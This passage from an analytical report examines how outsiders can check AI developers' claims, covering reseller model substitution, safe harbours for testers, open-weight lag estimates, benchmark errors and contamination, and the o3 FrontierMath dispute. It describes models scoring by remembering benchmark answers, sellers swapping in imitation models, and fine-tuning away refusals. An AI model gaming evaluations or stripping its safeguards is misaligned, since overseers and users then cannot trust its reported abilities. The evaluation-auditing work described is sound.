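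Tian's solution is to send the same conversation to the official API four times, then rank the reseller's reply and the four official ones by how genuine they look. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it will come last one time in five, and a single last place proves nothing. But it would come last four turns in a row in only one of 625 conversations. With four turns checked, the method caught 81% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged honest services 5.6% of the time. The 16 official replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

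A dishonest seller could also train a weaker model to imitate the answers that identify a stronger one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers did this. Auditors can also look for discrepancies in a reseller's bills and response times, as the software in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) does.

All the methods that confirm a model's identity need a trusted reference, either the weights or the official service. They can expose a reseller that substitutes a different model, but they can't show that a developer's own API serves the model it announced. That would require the developer's cooperation. Some processors have a sealed area that can sign a statement of which software and weights produced a reply. Cai and colleagues found that such a system lost less than 3% of its overall speed when handling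 64 requests at once. Ristea and Mavroudis note that running it for a large commercial service would take a great deal of engineering and wouldn't protect against a provider that controls the whole signing process.

### Permission to test

A test of everyday work looks like normal use, so testers are unlikely to need anyone's permission. In computer security or biology, the same request could come from a researcher or a criminal, and a filter will often block both. A blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Trying to get around the filter may break the terms of use, and the provider can then close the account or take legal action. A provider may also demand proof of identity before it gives access to its strongest models.

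Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, based on a study of seven leading developers, says AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms or suspending researchers who report flaws. It attributes this to the companies' fear of exposing flaws in their products.

Providers also have good reasons to limit access. A model that helps researchers find security holes can help criminals find them too. Competitors can train their own models on a provider's answers, and seeing the full reasoning or token probabilities would make the copying easier. Letting outsiders search a company's logs for faults could expose customers' private data. These concerns justify some limits, but the same limits also shield a company from unwelcome results, and a researcher whose account is suspended may be unable to tell which purpose the suspension served.

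One proposal is a safe harbour, a promise that people who test in good faith and follow certain rules won't face legal action or lose their accounts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, companies' existing protections covered security research but not broader work on safety and trustworthiness. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide for themselves who was acting in good faith.

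US law doesn't fill the gap. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Copyright Office acknowledged the problem but granted no exemption from the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks. Some AI research may still carry legal risk under that rule or the anti-hacking law.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, published a voluntary safe harbour for AI testing. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), organisations that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers, grant them limited exemptions from the terms of use, and support them if someone else makes a claim against them. The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The shop could adopt it for its own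 agent, but that wouldn't bind the company whose model the agent uses.

In the same month, Brundage and colleagues recommended that governments and developers create safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice. In November, Congress was still considering several competing AI safety proposals, and Anthropic had shared a draft bill that would require registered outside evaluators to review the largest developers regularly. A summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), mentions no protection for anyone else who tests a model and describes the bill as an early, private draft.

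## What do open models let outsiders check?

A tester who downloads a model's weights doesn't need a provider to keep the service unchanged, disclose its settings or grant permission. But the strongest models are still closed, so outsiders often have to check claims about them by extrapolating from open models they can examine.

### What a download adds

An open-weight model is a set of files. Two testers can each calculate a checksum, a short code derived from every byte of a file, and if the codes match, they have the same model. They can store the model and repeat a test years later, though they still have to record the software, numerical precision and settings. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw among the benefits of open weights.

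With the weights, a tester can read the probability of every token, see the model's full reasoning and study the activity inside the network. The tester can also train the model further, for instance to remove its refusals and find out whether it can do a task it had refused.

Few developers of leading open-weight models publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does publish it for OLMo, the best-known family of fully open models. Anyone can search OLMo's training text for benchmark questions. An exact match reveals contamination, but a search can miss reworded or translated questions.

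Outsiders who have a model's weights but not its training data can check only indirectly whether it saw a benchmark's questions in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in a popular mathematics benchmark. The model completed about 55% of the questions word for word, but none from a set published after its release.

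### From an open model to a closed one

Suppose a company claims that its closed model can do some task, and a few months later an open model does it in a way anyone can check. The company's claim is then more credible, because the task is possible for a language model and the best closed models are usually ahead of the best open ones.

If an open model can do a task, the leading closed models usually can too, but not always. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, so its success there would have been a poor reason to expect the same from Astra. The inference is safest for kinds of work in which the closed model is known to lead. Even then, it supports only the claim that the closed model can do the task, and doesn't confirm how often it succeeds, what it costs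 or when it first succeeded.

If no open model can do a task, that is only weak evidence against a company's claim that its model can, until open models have had time to catch up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true. If it's true, an open model has a 10% chance of doing the task within two months and an 80% chance within a year. If it's false, those chances are 2% and 20%, since open developers may succeed even if the company hasn't. If no open model can do the task after two months, the reader should still give the claim a 48% chance. After a year, that falls to 20%.

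### How long is the delay?

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, counting a statistical tie as a match. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

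*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis to measure how far open models trail closed ones. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until a better open model is released, figures from launch day make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

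In computer security, AISI found a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, covers the newer GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The longest estimate in the table comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

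| Source | Basis of comparison | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks | Best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | Security tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Index of security benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
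| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

A model's measured capability can depend heavily on the choice of test. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported itself, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. It was five months behind on AISI's short security tasks and about eight months behind on CAISI's full set of tests.

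Open developers' own scores need checking as much as anyone else's, but outsiders can check them. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, and first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, one point below Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. DeepSeek's GPQA score was accurate, but its selection of benchmarks made the model look closer to the frontier than CAISI's did. However, outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check CAISI's result.

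A lag in months also says little about how often the weaker model fails. CAISI gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. The chance that a model solves a task is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 3^{-(\theta - \delta)/200}}$$

V4 Pro's ability score was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 a 75% chance of solving it and GPT-5.5 a 93% chance.

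The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. But some figures could also overstate the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and a poor hosting service can lower an open model's score.

All five estimates measure how long open models took to catch up with earlier closed models, so they don't predict how long open developers will need to match today's frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that restrictions on chips, and on training from closed models' answers, could widen the gap to an estimated nine months. For now, an outsider can reasonably look for an open model that matches a claim made last winter, but has no reason to expect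 one that matches a claim made last month.

### A claim from April, tested in October

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a security hole. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, so most people had no way to check the claim. AISI tested it and reported one of the largest jumps in security skills it had seen.

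Open models didn't match it immediately. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's code. The Decoder reported that K3 was the best open model so far at such tasks, but that it failed at the hardest levels and was far behind the leading American models. A reader might have taken this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

GLM-5.3 made that reading much harder to defend. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model was also strong at building complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and objects to the release of such a model without serious safeguards. But the weights are public, so outsiders can test the claim themselves. In October, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox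 browser. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it turned public security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

A published fix helps an attacker find the vulnerability, so the task in this experiment was easier than starting from nothing. The experiment confirms that a language model can write such exploits, which makes Anthropic's claim about Mythos more believable. It can't confirm what Mythos did in April, or Anthropic's statement that its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it.

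### DeepSeek-R1 and a claim about method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasoned at length before it answered. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning for this but didn't publish the details of the training, and it hid the model's full reasoning. Outsiders could measure the model's scores but couldn't test whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the way it reasoned.

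On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. DeepSeek also published a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describing how it had trained the model.

The most informative experiment in the paper concerned a preliminary model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned to predict text but had no special training in reasoning. It set the model problems, mainly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem and earned a reward for each correct one, plus a reward for following the required format. Training then made the better answers in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely. For an answer with reward $r_i$, the strength of this push is

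$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a training weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning to imitate, but its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly rechecked its own work. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition exam for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

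DeepSeek didn't publish its training data or code, so others had to work from the paper. Within days, a Berkeley group led by the doctoral student Jiayi Pan tried the method on a number puzzle, in a project called TinyZero. A model with 3 billion parameters learned to try a solution, check it and revise it, using less than $30 of computing. A model with half a billion parameters only learned to guess.

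A larger replication had more trouble. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, applied DeepSeek's published method to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and scored 30% on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same starting model. The team reached 50% after adding four techniques of its own, and published its code and data. The idea therefore worked outside DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's paper had left out details the team needed to match the reported score.

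Other researchers disputed what the training had actually done:

- Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek's starting model already produced some self-correcting remarks before any reinforcement learning. They also traced part of the growth in length to a flaw in the method. It spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty, and the model has less reason to keep its mistakes short.
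- Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training by pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had many attempts. This suggests that training made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach. *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, disagreed. After much longer training, its model solved some problems that the original never solved in any number of attempts tried.
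- Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or OLMo models.

The last result casts doubt on the many replications that used only Qwen models, because some of their gains might have come without a useful reward. Wu and colleagues found signs that the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had memorised questions. When they used newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced a steady improvement. These objections don't refute DeepSeek's central idea, but a convincing replication now needs more than one family of models and some new problems. None of this work can establish how OpenAI trained o1, since another method might produce similar behaviour.

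### A model that learned from another model

DeepSeek's paper compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after learning to imitate answers written mostly by R1, a technique known as distillation, and 47% after reinforcement learning alone. The distilled version reasoned at length without any reinforcement learning of its own, so a model's long reasoning doesn't reveal how its developer trained it.

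Distillation also makes it harder to treat open models as independent evidence about closed ones. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, though several of them deny it. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning in the peer-reviewed version of its paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, but acknowledged that its web data contained text from OpenAI's models.

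If an open model learned a skill from a closed model's answers, outsiders can't learn from its success how the closed model acquired that skill. Its success is still good evidence that the closed model has the skill, since the closed model wrote those answers. Researchers can test a method better by starting from a fully open model, because they can search its training data for solutions written by other models.

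### Running a large model, and rebuilding one

Anyone can download an open model for free, but testers have to pay for the hardware to run a large one. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least fourteen processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A tester would probably rent two servers with eight processors each, which leaves 230 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. At $2.50 an hour each, the sixteen processors cost $40 an hour, even when idle.

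The 250 agent runs in the earlier example cost $14,000. For the same amount, a tester could rent these servers for 350 hours. To finish the runs in that time, the servers would have to generate about 200 tokens a second across many simultaneous runs. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter would let them fit on seven processors, but the tester would then be testing a compressed version of the model.

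A small test is cheaper to run through a company that hosts the model. AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at their developers' prices, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the tester then depends on the host's settings again. Someone with a good gaming computer can avoid that by running a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on such a machine trailed the frontier by a year or less.

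Rebuilding a frontier model from scratch is far more expensive. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million processor-hours to train V3, the model behind R1. At $2.50 an hour, that would cost about $7 million, excluding failed experiments and earlier research. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 20 times as much computation as V3, and xAI's Grok 4 about 150 times as much, but labels both figures speculative. At V3's cost per calculation, repeating those training runs would cost roughly $140 million for GPT-5 and $1 billion for Grok 4. Both models date from 2025, and spending has continued to grow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

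Almost no one outside the largest companies can afford to replicate a model independently at that cost. A university that raised the billion dollars would still lack the training data and methods, which developers of closed models keep secret.

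## How far can published benchmark scores replace one's own tests?

Outsiders who can't run a frontier model at length or rebuild it can still look up its scores. Developers publish many of them with each release, and independent groups such as Epoch AI repeat some of the tests. For a fixed set of exam questions, a large developer's score is usually close to what an outsider would get. But even an accurate score can mislead, because the questions may be faulty, the model may have seen the answers, or the developer may have picked the best of many versions or tested a different system from the one it sells.

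### Do developers report their scores accurately?

Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, with the results of its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
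| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used another evaluator's figure that the company had endorsed. For each model, it then divided the gap between the two scores by the standard error of its own result:

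$$z = \frac{\text{developer's score} - \text{Epoch AI's score}}{\text{standard error}}$$

A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if its z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. No model's z-score was above 1.0 or below −1.0, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

The test could have missed an overstatement smaller than about 4 to 6 points, because the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points. The errors are large mainly because GPQA-Diamond has few questions. Both sides used the same questions, so their difficulty can't explain a gap between the two scores. But Epoch AI treated the developer's score as exact, although it also varies from run to run.

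Six of the seven developers that published a figure reported a higher score than Epoch AI measured, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about one time in eight, so this is at most weak evidence that developers' scores are optimistic. A one-point gap would also rarely change a decision.

The gap was much larger for one model outside the comparison. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI blames differences in settings, but it couldn't tell which ones because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

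GPQA-Diamond is also one of the easiest benchmarks to repeat. The questions are multiple choice, a program can mark them, and the model needs no elaborate harness. *Evaluation Cards*, which analyses about 100,000 published results on many benchmarks, found much less agreement. In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold makes no allowance for chance, and the setups often differed, so these two factors may explain most of the gaps. Readers can seldom make such comparisons, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark.

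Even a confirmed benchmark score is evidence only about tasks similar to those in the test. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, is confident that models with high GPQA scores are good at answering similar questions. Doctoral students also have to choose a question, run experiments and work out why they failed, which GPQA doesn't test, even though people often describe it as "PhD-level science".

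### Faulty tasks and remembered answers

Software benchmarks can contain faulty tasks, which is a more serious problem than misreported scores. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

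In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", so a programmer who repaired the fault without creating a function of that name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for work beyond what was described. In one of these, the description covered a single fault, but the tests required repairs to three.

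The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that repaired everything correctly, but couldn't guess the hidden requirements, might therefore score only about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find many tests that accept bad repairs.

Models may also have seen the answers in training, because the projects and their repairs are public. To find out, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description. In one case, Gemini needed only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples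 by hand.

Memory is especially useful on the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning contained a recollection of when the software had introduced it. A model can gain points on such a task by remembering more, without getting better at repairing software. OpenAI did not estimate how many points any model gained from memory.

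OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best success rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. It didn't review the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

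A score of 80.3% is suspiciously high for a benchmark in that condition. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers complained most often that the tests were too lenient, which raises scores. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the total, mostly had faults that can make a correct repair fail. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 75%, so the best model must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing a hidden requirement or remembering the repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

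Careful review by experts doesn't always prevent such errors. FrontierMath consists of original problems that mathematicians wrote and other mathematicians checked. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that on 12 June it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12.

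A wrong answer key marks correct answers as wrong, so it tends to lower every model's score. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, notes that scores rose after the correction but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old scores therefore ranked the models reasonably well on these problems but understated how many they could solve.

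### The best of 27 versions

Developers try many versions of a model before a release and naturally want to publish the best result. This caused a row in April 2025, when Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that it hadn't released. When the arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd. The arena's operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

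Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at several universities and Cohere, a company that competes with Meta, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the arena before the release. Publishing the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of n ratings is too high by an average of

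$$c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 versions, $c_n$ is about 2. With a typical error of 10 points, the best-looking version would seem 20 points better than it is. On the arena's scale, a 20-point lead means that voters prefer one model to another about 53% of the time, which can be enough to move a model up several places.

The arena replied that it publishes a rating only for the version a company releases. It also objected that the paper's simulation treated all versions as equally good, when companies use these tests to find the version people like best. The reply largely answers the worry about luck, because a released version keeps collecting votes and its rating moves towards its true value. But it's still unclear what the rating means, because a company that tests 27 versions on the same voters learns what those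 voters like, and someone who needs help with accounts may not share their taste.

When a developer runs a benchmark itself, outsiders may never learn how many versions it tried, and no new votes come in to correct a lucky score.

### What happened to o3's 25%?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said that every existing product scored below 2% on FrontierMath and that o3 could get over 25% with "aggressive" test-time compute. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured a score of about 10%, BusinessGhana reported.

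Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's score for o3 was higher than Epoch AI's. OpenAI might have used a better harness, allowed more test-time compute, or tested o3 on a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 and Epoch AI used 290. The model had probably changed as well. OpenAI said it had tuned the released o3 for speed, according to Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (2025). ARC Prize also found that the released model did significantly worse than the December preview on ARC Prize's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

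OpenAI's December results had included a second, lower score that matched Epoch AI's, so the company had not hidden it, but most people remembered the 25%. All the explanations for the gap may be partly right, and outsiders can't work out how much each contributed without the December system and its settings. Epoch AI's 10% was the better guide for customers, but it neither confirmed nor refuted the claim that a system had once scored 25%.

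People were already suspicious of the 25% because OpenAI had paid for the test, a fact that became public only after the o3 preview. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) called it "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, meaning questions the developer hasn't had the chance to prepare for. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that raised the issue, claimed that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding.

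According to The Decoder, Elliot Glazer, the project's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. The set wasn't ready, and the economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, complained of muddled messages about it. One Epoch AI official had suggested that it already existed, while Glazer said the team was still working on it.

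With later models, Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath gave it an advantage. The 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is a later set of 48 research problems. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 28 in Tier 4. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4 it did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 18% and 50% of these two groups in Tier 4, and Epoch AI described this in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* as "no evidence of over-fitting".

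These results make a large advantage in Tier 4 unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one, because the held-out problems may have been easier. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI lacked access to the solutions for only 53 problems, and the 10-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points. OpenAI could also read those 53 problems, so it could have tried to solve them itself. None of these comparisons involved o3.

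Current models score far higher than the disputed results. On the uncorrected Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4. If that refers to the 41 private problems in the corrected set, Astra missed only one. The benchmark can now barely measure whether the next model is better.

### Secret questions

Epoch AI has published only twelve FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest private so that solutions don't end up in training data. This also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can open Epoch AI's logs for GPQA-Diamond and read each reply and its mark, but the logs for FrontierMath cover only ten public problems. Any programmer could have found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, while few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could see the faulty problems in FrontierMath.

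To test a closed model, the owner of a secret test still has to send the questions to the model's developer. Before GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy were available through an API, Epoch AI tested them on *FrontierMath Tier 4* through their web apps and graded the answers by hand. The private problems therefore passed through the computers of OpenAI, Google and xAI. ARC Prize calls the games on which it scored GPT-6 Astra "Semi-Private".

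To exploit test questions sent to its model, a company would have to find them among its users' requests, solve them and train a model on the answers. The post about FrontierMath's funding says it is "quite unlikely" that companies would search their logs for questions. An outsider would have trouble proving whether a company had done so. The problem doesn't arise with an open-weight model, because the test's owner can run the model on their own computers.

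A test's owner can write new questions for each round and publish the old ones afterwards, so that others can check them for mistakes. That gets expensive when the questions have to challenge a frontier model. A host of Epoch AI's podcast speaks of spending millions of dollars to build such benchmarks. For questions that are already public, OpenAI recommends password protection and marker strings, which help developers keep the files out of their training data but depend on their cooperation.

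Another solution is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The problems are public, but there was no known solution for a model to memorise. The model has to write a proof that a program can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). Once someone publishes a solution to a problem, later models may have seen it, so that problem becomes less useful as a test.

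### What a score has to report

A score is much easier to check if its publisher records the details in a standard form. The *Evaluation Cards* project draws on Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection for test results, and adds information about each benchmark and model. The cards show which settings are missing, who reported the result, and whether other reports disagree. They can also clarify short claims. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

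In the project's collection, 96.5% of published results omit at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature is missing from 93.9% and the token limit from 95.6%. No result from an agent benchmark includes the test plan or the limits on the agent. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider reported a score. In these cases, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers supplied none.

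That zero may partly be due to the project missing some disclosures, since developers sometimes put settings in a footnote, as OpenAI did with GPT-5's effort level. But readers are still badly served if they have to hunt for a footnote. The cards don't grade developers or require them to fill the gaps.

The project's minimum for repeating a test is the temperature and the token limit, plus the harness, test plan and limits for agents. The troubles with o3, Llama 4 and the software benchmarks suggest a longer list. A checkable score should come with:

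- The exact version of the model, and whether outsiders can use it. Meta's arena rating belonged to a version they couldn't download.
- The version of the benchmark and the questions used. FrontierMath scores from before and after the June 2026 correction aren't directly comparable.
- The prompt, harness, tools, reasoning effort, temperature and token limit.
- The number of runs and the margin of error. If the model gave several answers to a question, the report should state whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best attempt.
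- The number of model versions the developer tried on the benchmark before it chose one.
- The names of those who ran and marked the test. xAI marked Grok 4's answers to a mathematics olympiad itself, "without much transparency" according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*.
- Who paid for the benchmark, and who has seen its questions and answers.
- The full logs. For a secret test, the owner can publish sample questions with their logs and a list of every correction.

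## When can the result be checked without access to the model?

Outsiders can check a result without access to the model when the result is something they can examine, such as a proof or a program. If they rely on a benchmark score, they have to trust the people who ran the test.

Outsiders can sometimes check a result without access to the model because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 is the answer takes a minute. A program that is hard to write can be easy to run. To learn whether a proposed molecule blocks an enzyme, a chemist has to make it and measure its effect, which takes a laboratory but much less work than making and measuring ten thousand candidates.

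Checking a result shows only whether it is correct. A developer that announces a discovery by its AI is also making a claim about how the result was produced, and confirming that claim usually requires the developer's own records.

### What OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026

In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company announced that an internal system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a prize of $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, driven by an outside force f, they are

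$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

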